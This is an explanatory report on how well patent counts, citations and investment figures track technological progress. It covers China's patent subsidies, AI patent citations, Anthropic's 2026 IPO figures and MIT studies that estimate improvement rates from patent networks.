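In January 2021 CNIPA told local governments to end all filing subsidies by that June and to phase out payments for granted patents by 2025. It also investigates "irregular" applications, such as those that copy or invent results. In 2024 it investigated 597,000, about 10.2% of that year's filings, according to China IP Law Update's *CNIPA Releases Report on the Development of Building a Strong Intellectual Property* (2025).

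Chinese applicants filed 1.34 million invention patent applications in 2020 and 1.77 million in 2025, an increase of 32%, according to China IP Law Update's *China 2025 Patent Filing Trends*. Applications for utility models, however, fell by 16.8% in 2025, to 2.65 million. Utility models are a cheaper kind of patent for small improvements, and Chinese examiners traditionally approved them without checking whether the improvements were new.

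Grants fell as well. Xinhua's *Chinese mainland reaches 5.32 mln invention patents, trademarks close to 50 mln* (2026) reports that CNIPA granted 972,000 invention patents in 2025. That was 7% fewer than in 2024, and grants of utility models fell by 27%. National Law Review's *CNIPA Releases 2025 Statistics* (2026) suggests that the causes are the campaign against irregular filings and a new examination of utility models. China therefore appears to have advanced in 2025 if measured by invention applications, but to have declined if measured by grants. WIPO's worldwide figures, published in November 2026, stop at 2025, so they do not yet cover the first year after the deadline for ending all subsidies.

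Some of the growth in filings probably reflects growth in research, but China also set officials a new target of 12 "high-value" invention patents per 10,000 people by 2025. It reached 16, according to CNIPA. A patent can qualify if its owner has also patented the invention abroad or has kept the patent in force for more than ten years. Researchers use the same two criteria to identify valuable patents, so the target gives local governments a reason to encourage patents that only look valuable.

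### Inventions filed abroad, and renewals

The simplest correction is to count only inventions that someone has tried to protect in more than one country, since filing abroad costs far more than filing at home. A patent family groups the copies of one invention filed in different countries, but an applicant who splits an invention into four filings at home may still end up with four families. Analysts therefore often count only families with filings in at least two countries.

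A quicker version counts applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets applicants keep open the option of seeking patents in more than 150 countries with a single filing. In 2025 Chinese applicants filed 73,718 of these and American applicants filed 52,617, according to eTrade for all, a partnership led by the United Nations. China's lead is 1.4 to one by this count, compared with nearly four to one in all applications.

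WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026) reports that these treaty filings grew by an average of only 0.1% a year worldwide between 2020 and 2025. Over the same period, Chinese applicants' filings at home grew by nearly 6% a year. Much of the recent growth in patenting has therefore been in inventions that nobody tried to protect abroad. Such inventions can still be valuable, because a firm that sells only in China has little need for a foreign patent. Policy can affect treaty counts too, since China's central government began to subsidise foreign filings by smaller firms in 2009.

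Correcting patent counts for renewals can change the trend they show. Schankerman and Pakes, whose work Griliches surveys, used renewal records to adjust patent totals in France, Germany and Britain. Patents per scientist had fallen sharply between 1965 and 1975, which looked like a decline in inventiveness. After the adjustment, the value of patents per scientist was stable in Germany and Britain and had dropped only slightly in France. But an analyst would have had to wait years for this result, because renewal records build up over a patent's whole life.

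### A correction that reverses a ranking

China had about six times as many AI patents granted in 2024 as the United States, but American AI patents have received more forward citations, which are references from later patents. In Stanford HAI's count of citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, American patents had received 51.9% and Chinese patents 29.8%.

The two comparisons cover different years, which favours the United States. It held 42.8% of AI patents granted in 2015, and those patents have had a decade to collect citations, while most of China's are recent. A fairer comparison would count each patent's citations over the same number of years after it was granted.

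A second difficulty is home bias. In every country, patents mostly cite other patents from the same country. This can favour the United States over China, even though China has more patents, because American law requires applicants to disclose any relevant earlier work they know of, so American patents tend to cite far more. Suppose 1,000 American patents make 20 citations each, 5,000 Chinese patents make three each, and 80% of each country's citations go to its own patents, with the rest going to the other country's. American patents then receive 16,000 citations from home and 3,000 from China, or 19,000 in total. Chinese patents receive 12,000 from home and 4,000 from the United States, or 16,000 in total. The United States receives more citations with a fifth as many patents, even though the example assumes no difference in quality.

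The real figures show some sign of this problem. Stanford HAI notes that American filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones much less. The American lead in citations must therefore come largely from American patents citing each other.

The meaning of a patent citation is also uncertain. Examiners add many citations, which Griliches compares to references an author adds to a paper because the editor insists. Karashima and Inoue (2025) warn in *Technological Complexity Based on Japanese Patent Data* that examiners' habits and strategic patenting bias citation measures.

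*Patent Quality* (Higham, de Rassenfosse and Jaffe, 2021) compared several common measures of a patent's quality that become available after the grant and found that they generally disagreed, a broader criticism that Stanford HAI itself mentions. The features of a patent that predicted one measure often failed to predict another, and the pattern varied by technology. An analyst can therefore get a different answer by choosing a different measure.

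Some evidence also supports using citations. Griliches describes a study of CT scanners in which Trajtenberg (1990) found that plain patent counts tracked the makers' research spending, while counts weighted by citations tracked the benefits to users more closely. Other researchers have since tested whether citations predict measured performance across many technologies.

Citations are of limited use for judging new patents. Most AI patents receive their first citation within two to three years, and national differences take about six years to settle. Seol, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic technology impact analysis*, tried to get around the delay by training a model on 10,851 battery patents to predict citations from 44 facts available when a patent is granted. The length of time owners renewed their patents differed between those with high predicted impact and the rest, which suggests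 the predictions contain some information about value. But a model trained to predict citations will also reproduce their biases.

### Secrecy orders

Public patent counts omit patents and applications that governments keep secret, and no correction can restore them. Under the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies review patent applications whose publication might harm national security. If an agency objects, the Patent Office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and neither publishes nor grants the application while the order lasts. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, according to figures obtained by the Federation of American Scientists. China has a separate system for defence patents, which it does not normally publish.

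The US patent office receives roughly 600,000 applications a year, so secrecy orders hardly affect the total. They could matter a great deal in particular fields, since agencies may hide an invention because it performs well. A 1971 screening list for reviewers included solar cells with an efficiency above 20%, well beyond what ordinary cells could do at the time. If such orders were common in a field, its published patents would understate the best performance achieved.

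Secrecy orders can also change what inventors do next. Gross (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied more than 11,000 patent applications that the American government kept secret during the Second World War. The affected firms shifted their patenting to other technologies, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, long after the government had lifted most of the orders. Low counts in the technologies they left therefore partly reflected the earlier orders.

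### What an AI patent covers

The hazard-mapping system in Stanford HAI's list predicts when and where a hazard will strike and marks nearby infrastructure on a map. The third example, from China, predicts how much computing power the services in a cluster of machines will need and assigns it automatically. All three examples, including the headset, apply machine learning to particular products and services, and none is a better general-purpose model. Denmark's AI patents are concentrated in energy and wind power. A country's AI patent count may therefore be better evidence of how widely its firms apply AI than of whether they can build the strongest models.

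The developers of those models have reasons to avoid patents. Training methods, like the manufacturing processes in the 1994 survey, are used inside a company's own facilities, so a patent would reveal them to rivals whose copying would be hard to detect. Other valuable assets, such as the trained model itself, are easier to protect through secrecy. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank* also made software patents riskier by holding that carrying out an abstract idea on a computer does not make it patentable. A method may also be out of date before an examiner reviews the application.

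OpenAI had hardly any patents when it released ChatGPT in 2022, and in 2025 it produced 19 of the year's 95 notable models, more than any other organisation. Google, which has long patented heavily, came second with 12, so a low patent count does not indicate either weakness or strength. In 2019 Google received an American patent on the transformer, the design behind almost all large language models. Its rivals built their models on the same design, and a count of grants gives that patent the same weight as any other.

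## Investment counts: what the money figures include and what money buys

A company can train a leading AI model without publishing a paper or filing a patent, but it still has to pay for staff and computers. Investment figures might therefore reveal work that publication and patent counts miss. But reports use the word "investment" for several different quantities, and for one company in one year these can differ by a factor of more than 100.

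### What the totals include

Stanford HAI puts corporate investment in AI at $581.7 billion worldwide in 2025, up 130% from 2024. Private investment, including venture capital (money that specialist funds pay for shares in young companies), made up $344.7 billion of this total. Mergers and acquisitions made up $214.4 billion, and the rest was minority stakes and public share offerings.

Much of this money does not pay for research. When one company buys another, the price goes to the former owners, and the same staff may carry on with the same computers. A drop in acquisitions also accounts for more than half of the 44% fall in the total between 2021 and 2023. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) therefore treats these totals as broad signals of where capital is going, not as measures of new productive capital.

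The total also leaves out a great deal of research. Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026) notes that the series omits public funding, companies' internal research budgets and their capital spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. It also excludes publicly traded companies, so Google's spending on its own models does not appear. *Power Couple?* (2026) adds an estimate of companies' own spending to China's private investment for 2024, which raises the figure from $9.3 billion to about $33.7 billion. The estimate is rough because it works backwards from a 2025 figure using the worldwide growth rate.

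Public research budgets are separate from private investment and much smaller. By Stanford HAI's count, the American government spent about $5.9 billion on AI grants and contracts in 2024, roughly a twentieth of the $109.1 billion that private investors put into American AI companies. European figures are not comparable because many European contracts list the maximum the government might spend instead of what it spent.

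### One company in 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had to publish detailed accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter and about $895.4 billion in future spending commitments (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. Only $70 billion was due within 12 months (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*).

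The company spent far less on research. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that it spent $9.7 billion in the first half of the year on computing and infrastructure to develop future models. Two figures from the share sale were larger. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised a record sum, and Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) gives the value of the whole company at the sale price.

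| Figure for Anthropic, 2026 | Amount | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Research computing, first half | $9.7 billion | The cost of computing for future models |
| Operating expenses, third quarter | $17.5 billion | Research, salaries, serving customers and other costs |
| Commitments due within 12 months | $70 billion | Bills that will soon arrive |
| Share sale, November | $81.3 billion | What investors paid for the shares on offer |
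| All commitments | $895.4 billion | Purchases and leases stretching over about two decades |
| Value at the offer price | $1.5 trillion | The price of one share times the number of shares |

Even the expenses include items unrelated to building models. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, notes that $2.0 billion of the third-quarter total was a non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations. Share sale totals can also include money that doesn't go to the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states that existing shareholders would sell some of the shares on offer and that the company would receive none of the money from those shares.

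Of the money figures, valuation is the furthest removed from research. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the offer price on their first day of trading, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Its value rose by about half a trillion dollars overnight, with no matching change in its models or research budget.

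### Announcements and commitments

The simplest error is counting an announcement as spending. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan for data centres in the United States. Stanford HAI gives the planned investment as between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029, but headlines used the larger figure, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) refers to pledges of $500 billion over four years. An analyst who counted the full $500 billion as 2025 spending would have recorded nearly as much from this one announcement as the worldwide total for corporate AI investment that year.

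A signed contract is better evidence than a plan. Kahn points out that Anthropic owes much of its committed money even if customers barely use its models, while many of those customers can leave with little or no notice. But the total depends on which contracts an analyst counts. Kahn derived several figures from the October prospectus: at least $389.9 billion for four large suppliers, at least $475 billion for all the main cloud partners, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. A week later Anthropic gave its own total of $895.4 billion, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reported a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments not included in that total.

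Some contracts also let either party leave early. *Meet the father of Claude*, a summary by the investment firm InterCapital, describes a deal under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029. The deal is worth up to $45 billion, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so at any time Anthropic is committed to only about three months of payments, or $3.75 billion.

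### Money that appears twice

Suppliers of computing often invest in the AI companies that buy from them. According to InterCapital, Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a similar arrangement from November 2025, when Microsoft offered up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed $30 billion to Microsoft's cloud.

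These deals can make a sum of money look several times larger than it is. Suppose a cloud company pays $5 billion for shares in an AI developer. The developer spends the money renting the cloud company's computers, and the cloud company spends the rent on chips. A database of private investment records $5 billion, the developer's accounts show $5 billion of computing costs, and the cloud company reports $5 billion of capital spending. Adding the three figures gives $15 billion, but the money bought only $5 billion worth of chips.

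Announcements can overlap too. Stanford HAI's timeline for 2025 includes both Stargate and OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle, which will supply computing capacity for Stargate, so adding the two would count some data centres twice. Credit also makes the timing of spending harder to follow. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes that cover Anthropic's chip rent, with interest that compounds instead of falling due in cash. Anthropic can therefore use the chips well before it pays for them.

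An analyst can avoid most double counting by measuring at a single point in the chain of payments. For physical capacity, the best point is probably the purchase of chips and buildings, since share sales and rental contracts mostly serve to fund those purchases.

### Labels, prices and state funds

Funders can raise an investment count by relabeling existing spending. Suppose a ministry spends $1 billion a year on computer science and describes 20% of it as AI one year and 60% the next. Its reported AI budget triples, although the same people may be doing the same work. Stanford HAI guards against one form of this in its US figures by counting a long-running award only from the point where AI first appears in it. The count would still rise if an agency added the word "AI" to work it would have funded anyway.

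The definition of an AI company is equally loose. Of the $344.7 billion in private investment in 2025, $143.2 billion went to the category that covers AI infrastructure, models, research and governance. Most of the rest went to companies that apply AI to areas such as medicine, finance or advertising. Their success would be weak evidence of who can build the strongest models.

Price rises are another source of error. If spending doubles while prices rise by 25%, it buys only 60% more (2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6). Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under its long contracts. Skilled people can be expensive too. In July 2025 Google hired key staff from the start-up Windsurf and agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license some of its technology.

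Adjusting investment figures for price changes would require an index of the prices of what AI companies buy, and Our World in Data could not find one. It uses American consumer prices instead, which show what else the money could have bought. It also notes that some crucial AI technology has become much cheaper, so the adjusted figures may understate growth in what researchers can buy in some years and overstate it in others.

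Investment counts often leave out state money entirely. Chinese "guidance funds", which the government sets up to earn a return while serving its industrial priorities, put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to Stanford HAI. That is more than the $131.8 billion of private investment it records for China from 2013 to 2025. Private investment figures are therefore a poor basis for comparing American and Chinese funding. However, the $184 billion can't be added to a single year's figure, because it covers more than two decades.

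### Why equal sums buy unequal progress

Even a perfect record of research spending would not reveal how much progress the money bought. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, studied how the return on research has changed. They start from an identity:

improvement rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

The improvement rate comes from performance data, such as chip density or crop yields. The effective number of researchers is estimated by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that pay rises don't count as extra effort. Research productivity is the improvement rate divided by this number of researchers.

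Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The number grew at a steady rate of roughly 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, but sustaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers by the end as in the early 1970s. Productivity per researcher therefore fell by a factor of 18, or about 6.7% a year over 43 years (ln 18 ÷ 43), which means it halved roughly every ten years. For the American economy as a whole, they found that research productivity halved every 13 years, a result that *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) places at the centre of the dispute.

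Chip making is an unusually direct test of money as a proxy for progress. Over four decades, chip makers' research effort rose 18-fold, while chips improved at about the same rate as before. Rising budgets were therefore not a sign of accelerating progress, but progress would probably have slowed at constant budgets, since the industry needed the extra researchers to keep up.

Critics dispute how the study measures output. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why constant exponential growth should be the benchmark. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years for 43 years, it grows about three-million-fold, so a doubling at the end of that period adds about three million times as many transistors as the first one did. Measured instead by transistors added per researcher, productivity rose about 165,000-fold. Both calculations are correct, but forecasting the rate of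 improvement requires the exponential one.

The input measure may also overstate the research effort behind Moore's law. Chip companies' research budgets pay for work on speed, power use and design as well as density, and researchers working at the same time may duplicate one another's work. If effective effort grows only as the number of researchers to the power 0.75, an 18-fold increase counts as 8.7-fold, and the fall in productivity is about half as large, though still substantial.

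The cause is harder to establish. *Below the Surface* (2026) argues that physical limits and rising unit costs both affect Moore's law and are difficult to separate. It also notes that the cost of sequencing a genome fell from about $2.7 billion for the original Human Genome Project to less than $500. The comparison exaggerates the fall, because the project also had to develop its methods, but it shows why a forecaster should not apply the chip industry's record to every field. Lower productivity also does not mean that progress has stopped. As the blog Nintil explains, the study largely assumes steady progress and measures its cost. Boeing and Hünermund later applied the same method to China and Germany and also found a decline.

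### When money is a good indicator

Money figures can be recent. Anthropic published its accounts for the quarter ending 30 September on 2 November, 33 days later, whereas worldwide AI patent figures can be two years old. This advantage mostly applies to companies that sell shares to the public. For private AI companies, Stanford HAI has to rely on company statements and press reports of varying reliability.

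Actual spending is also hard to fake. A researcher can produce a weak paper with little effort, but a company that spends $1 billion gives up that money, and one that lies to investors about its spending risks lawsuits and prosecution. These protections are strongest for audited accounts, and Anthropic's third-quarter figures were unaudited. They are much weaker for announcements and labels, which take very little effort to produce.

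The case for using investment counts is strongest in fields where progress depends on something money can buy. AI developers need computing power to train models, and fusion researchers need large machines. In such fields, a sharp rise in real spending makes progress more likely if the money goes to the scarce input. Anthropic's $9.7 billion for research computing is therefore more useful to a forecaster than its $1.5 trillion valuation. In a field where progress depends on a new idea, extra money may only produce more attempts.

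Investment can also follow success. According to Allmind's record, investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September. Its annualised revenue had risen from about $1 billion at the start of the year to more than $5 billion by September. The higher valuation was at least partly a response to products customers were already buying, so it gave little early warning of them. The $13 billion raised at that valuation could still pay for later models.

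Research budgets may also leave out much of the money that drives invention. Bettencourt, Trancik and Kaur (2013), in *Determinants of the Pace of Global Innovation in Energy Technologies*, built a worldwide database of energy patents from 1970 to 2009. Patenting rose sharply in the last decade of that period, especially in renewable energy, even though research funding remained low. They explained the surge with a model in which research funding and growing markets reinforce each other. Sales give firms a reason to improve their products and the money to do so. To illustrate, if patents grow with the square root of the product of research funding and market size, a ninefold larger market triples patenting while research budgets stay flat.

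An analyst who tracked only public research budgets would have missed this surge. But the model explains patent counts, not the cost or efficiency of solar panels and wind turbines. More Chinese provinces began subsidizing patent applications that decade, so some of the increase may reflect incentives to file rather than better energy technology.

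## Patent counts tested against measured progress in many technologies

Some technologies have performance records that go back decades. Researchers can use these records to measure how fast each technology improved, then check whether those that improved quickly have more patents, or different kinds, than those that improved slowly. This is the closest thing to a direct statistical test of whether patents track capability.

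### Measuring an improvement rate

Studies of this kind describe each technology with one equation:

q = q0·exp(k(t − t0))

Here q is the performance metric in year t, q0 is its value in a starting year t0, and k is the improvement rate. If k is constant, performance doubles every ln 2 ÷ k years, or about every seven years when k = 0.10.

*Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) contains 398 measurements covering 30 technologies. To find a technology's rate of improvement, k, researchers choose a metric that matters to buyers, such as watt-hours per kilogram for batteries. They keep only the values that set a new record. If the series is long enough, they also drop values from before 1976, when their patent data begin. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the remaining values over time, and its slope is k.

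The rates vary widely. Performance doubled about every 13 months in optical communication (k = 0.65), and the number of transistors on a processor doubled every 23 months (k = 0.36). Performance took seven years to double for solar panels (k = 0.095) and 20 years for milling machines (k = 0.034). The straight lines fit well, with R² between 0.73 and 0.99, but some are based on very few data points. Solar panels have 35, while 3D printing and fuel cells have five each. Using record values also makes a good fit easier to get, since records can only rise.

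### Ten patent measures and 28 technologies

Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, compared the improvement rates of 28 of these technologies with their US patents. They used two classification systems together to select the patents for each technology. For example, a patent counted as a milling patent only if examiners had put it in both US class 409 and international class B23C. The patents dated from January 1976 to July 2013, and the number per technology ranged from 154 to 149,491.

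They then calculated ten measures for each set of patents and correlated each measure with k. The p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least as strong as the observed one if the measure and k were unrelated.

| Patent measure | Correlation with k | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Average citations received within three years | 0.76 | 0.0000026 |
| Average publication date of the patents cited | 0.72 | 0.000017 |
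| Average age of the patents cited | −0.59 | 0.001 |
| Average publication year | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| Average citations received | 0.48 | 0.009 |
| Share of citations received that came within three years | 0.39 | 0.039 |
| Share of patents cited more than 20 times | 0.38 | 0.043 |
| Number of patents | 0.33 | 0.085 |
| Share of references that are to scientific and other non-patent literature | 0.20 | 0.303 |
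| Share of references to patents in other technologies | 0.11 | 0.567 |

The plain patent count correlated only weakly with improvement rates. The correlation of 0.33 was not statistically significant, and the count accounted for about 11% of the variation. But 28 technologies are too few to show that the count is useless. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.63, which includes both no relation and a fairly strong one. Benson therefore overstated the result in telling MIT News, for *Patents forecast technological change*, that there was "almost zero correlation".

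*Correction* (Benson and Magee, 2016) changes a figure in the original text from 0.39 to 0.38 (p = 0.043). The figure is for the share of patents cited more than 20 times, so the change does not make the plain patent count significant.

Early citations had a much stronger correlation, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.88. When researchers try ten measures, one may look good by chance, so a common safeguard is to multiply each p-value by ten. After this correction, the result for early citations is still clearly significant, but the results for the two measures with correlations of 0.39 and 0.38 are not. Benson and Magee also randomly split the technologies into two groups of 14, ten times. The correlation varied much less between groups for early citations (a standard deviation of 0.07) than for the plain count (0.20).

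### Turning citations into a forecast

Benson and Magee's simplest model uses only x, the average number of citations that a technology's patents receive within three years:

k ≈ −0.23 + 0.16x

With two such citations per patent, k is −0.23 + 0.32 = 0.09, so performance doubles in about eight years. With three, k is 0.25 and performance doubles in less than three years. The extra citation raises the forecast improvement over a decade from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold.

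The model explains 53% of the variation in the improvement rate, k. Since the 28 rates have a standard deviation of 0.17, a typical error is about 0.12. For the technology with two early citations, one typical error either side of the prediction gives a range from −0.03 to 0.21, or from slight decline to doubling about every three years. The model can therefore separate very fast technologies from slow ones, but its errors are too large to predict when a technology will reach a given milestone.

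Adding the patents' average publication year raises the share explained to 64%. Newer technologies tend to improve faster, perhaps because developers only persist with a new approach if it is gaining on the old one. The original table rounded the coefficient on the year to 0.02. Because that coefficient multiplies a number near 2,000, the model gave an average technology a k of about 9, or roughly 8,000-fold growth every year. A correction changed the coefficient to 0.0155, which gives a sensible k of 0.23.

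Some of the remaining error comes from the performance records. Benson and Magee estimated that even a perfect theory would explain only 80–84% of the variation, because k is hard to measure.

### Why more patents need not mean faster progress

A large research effort may be a response to difficult problems, as the chip industry's record shows. A field with many patents could therefore easily be improving slowly.

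The size of a patent set also depends on where analysts draw the field boundary. If they split integrated circuits into ten equal subfields that all improve at the same rate, each would have a tenth of the patents but the same k, and an average such as citations per patent would hardly change. Patent counts also vary widely across technologies, so a few giant fields strongly influence an ordinary correlation. Benson and Magee's result therefore does not show that research effort makes no difference.

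Much of what improves a technology comes from outside it. Benson and Magee note that about 90% of a typical technology's patent citations go to patents in other technologies. They describe the world's growing stock of inventions and science as equally available to every field, though some fields are better able to use it.

*Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (Basnet and Magee, 2017) tested one explanation for this difference. In some technologies, changing one component forces engineers to redesign several others. A jet engine handles a lot of power under tight limits on weight and space, so its parts affect one another strongly. Chip designers can isolate components much more easily. In the theory, k is proportional to 1/d, where d is the average number of components affected by a change to one of them, including the changed component itself.

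They could not observe d directly for enough technologies, so they read 60 patents to find words that signal such problems, including "prevent" and "undesirable". They chose six keywords and counted them in the patents of 27 technologies. Improvement rates correlated with the inverse of the keyword count at 0.56 (p = 0.002). This supports the theory, though the keywords are a rough measure. The word "problem", for example, can also describe a machine that is slow.

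### Position in the citation network

Raw citation counts have known faults, including that they vary with each field's citing habits. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, looked for a measure less sensitive to these faults and chose centrality, which describes a patent's position in the network of all US patents.

The paths of citations between these patents can show how one invention led to another. A patent is central if many of these paths pass through it. The researchers scored each technology by the average centrality of the patents that its own patents cite. They could calculate this score without waiting for new patents to collect citations of their own.

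Some patents would be on many routes just because they are old or belong to a field that cites heavily. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the citations 1,000 times while preserving the number each patent made and received, the citations' ages, and how many stayed within a field. They compared each patent's real centrality with its centrality in the shuffled networks, then ranked the result from 0 to 1 against other patents of the same year.

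Average centrality explained 64% of the variance in the logarithm of the improvement rate, k, across 30 technologies, according to Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*. This isn't comparable with Benson and Magee's 64%, which is for k itself. Triulzi and colleagues tested centrality by repeatedly fitting the relation on 15 randomly chosen technologies and predicting the other 15. Centrality was more accurate than the alternatives and depended less on which technologies they used. Mariani, Medo and Lafond (2018) provide some separate support in *Early identification of important patents through network centrality*. They found that a different centrality measure, adjusted for age, identified important patents earlier than citation counts did.

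With X for a technology's average centrality, the fitted equation is roughly

k ≈ 1.2 × e^(6.16X − 5.02)

The factor of 1.2 corrects for converting back from logarithms. The estimated k is 0.09 for a technology with X = 0.4 and 0.32 for one with X = 0.6. The table compares some of Triulzi and Magee's published estimates with the measured rates.

| Technology | Measured k | k estimated from patents | Measured doubling time | Estimated doubling time |
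|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical communication | 0.651 | 0.375 | 1.1 years | 1.8 years |
| Semiconductor memory | 0.432 | 0.454 | 1.6 years | 1.5 years |
| Electronic computation | 0.330 | 1.020 | 2.1 years | 0.7 years |
| Genome sequencing | 0.293 | 0.124 | 2.4 years | 5.6 years |
| Solar panels | 0.095 | 0.161 | 7.3 years | 4.3 years |
| Magnetic materials | 0.048 | 0.179 | 14 years | 3.9 years |
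| Milling machines | 0.034 | 0.042 | 20 years | 17 years |

The estimates can distinguish memory chips from milling machines. But they were wrong by more than a factor of two for nine of the 30 technologies, even though the researchers had fitted the equation to those same technologies.

### From 30 technologies to 1,757

Singh and colleagues applied this method to 1,757 technologies, which cover 97% of the US patents granted between 1976 and 2015. They identified the technologies by pairing every US patent class with every international class and keeping the pairs that shared at least 100 patents and more than would be expected by chance. They estimated that more than 80% of these technologies improve by less than 25% a year.

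The number of patents explained only about 2% of the variation in the estimated rate. The fifth-largest technology, network management, had 64,666 patents and the highest estimated rate, at 228.8% a year. The sixth-largest, a group of enzyme techniques, had 59,221 patents and an estimated rate of 5.6%.

This supports Benson and Magee's result less strongly than the larger sample of 1,757 technologies, compared with their 28, suggests, because Singh and colleagues did not measure any of the new rates. They estimated them from centrality, after adjusting each patent's centrality for the size of its main patent class. The adjustment removes part of any link with size before the test begins. They point out that their technologies cut across patent classes, so a link could still have appeared, but a test on measured performance would be much more convincing.

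The estimates for software are the least reliable. The 20 fastest technologies on the list all involve software, but Singh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured long-term improvement in software. The 30 technologies used to fit the equation include no software field, and the fastest of them had a k of 0.65. A rate of 228.8% is far outside that range and would mean that performance more than tripled every year. Electronic computation is the closest comparison with a measured rate, and its patent estimate was about three times too high.

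*A comprehensive study of technological change*, from MIT News, gives a top rate of 216%, for a different software technology. It also reports that the researchers had founded a company to develop the system and applied for a patent on it, so they have a commercial interest in its success.

### How far the results can be trusted

Studies in this area often test the same technologies. Of the 30 that Triulzi and colleagues used, 28 came from Benson and Magee, so the two studies are not independent. The estimates were least accurate for the two added technologies, hybrid corn and magnetic materials, at about four times their measured rates of improvement. The method still correctly ranked hybrid corn among the slowest technologies, but it ranked magnetic materials much too high.

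The selection also leaves out failed technologies, because the researchers looked for long series of measurements in reputable sources, and people seldom publish decades of measurements for something that failed. The results therefore describe differences among technologies that lasted. Rotolo and colleagues found that studies of emergence also leave out failures.

Singh and colleagues used only US patents, arguing that most global companies want protection in such a large market. This is reasonable for comparing technologies, but it doesn't support ranking countries, because the results concern the average properties of all patents in a field, wherever the inventors live.

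The results also don't show that patents can reveal a change of pace, because each technology has one k and one set of averages covering several decades. If batteries suddenly began improving twice as fast, the averages would barely move at first. The little evidence on changes over time doesn't support using the plain count. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work by Magee's group, which found that performance kept growing exponentially even when the number of patents did not. A jump in yearly patents is therefore weak evidence that a technology has started to improve faster.

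As a check on timing, Benson and Magee repeated the analysis using only older patents and found similar correlations up to 12 years back, which they regard as a promising sign of predictive power. However, they were not forecasting future performance. Eight of the performance records end before 2000, and the one for aircraft ends in 1975, a year before the patent data begin.

In 2015, the same researchers forecast the rates of improvement of 11 emerging technologies for the next ten years. MIT News reported that online learning and digital representation would be among the fastest to improve, and food engineering and nuclear fusion among the slower ones. The article gave no rates, and a forecast of "slower" improvement is almost impossible to prove wrong without a number. A stated rate, k, for fusion could have been properly tested against the triple product, which physicists use to measure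 progress.

Genome sequencing shows that patents can underestimate progress. Its performance record in these studies, which ends in 2004, gives a k of 0.29, and in another data set sequencing costs fell at a rate of 0.84 a year. The estimate from patents was 0.12, which would have led an investor to expect a fairly ordinary technology.

Researchers have continued to use the method. *Dynamic Structures of Knowledge Production* (2025), a study of hydrogen technologies, describes improvement rates as "determined by the structure of patent citation networks", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Benson and Magee called it unacceptable to conclude that their patent measures cause faster progress. They suggested that important and quickly used inventions raise both the citations and the improvement rate. If so, encouraging inventors to cite one another more would raise the forecast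 without improving the technology.

### Extrapolating performance itself

Where a performance record exists, a forecaster can simply extend it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well this works, using costs instead of patents. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Each year the logarithm changes by an average amount μ, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, plus a random shock n. To forecast, they take the latest cost and extend the average past change. Shocks build up over time, so the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, grows in proportion to

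τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from not knowing the true μ. For a forecast ten years ahead, the sum is 30 if the record has five past changes and 15 if it has 20, so the longer record halves the squared error.

They checked the method by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from the data available in some past year and comparing it with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each from six years of data and up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew as the forecasts reached further ahead, much as the model predicted once they allowed for the tendency of one year's shock to carry over into the next. At the longest horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

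This test also favoured successful technologies. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen by about 13% a year. They also found that faster-improving technologies had larger random shocks, so their progress is harder to forecast.

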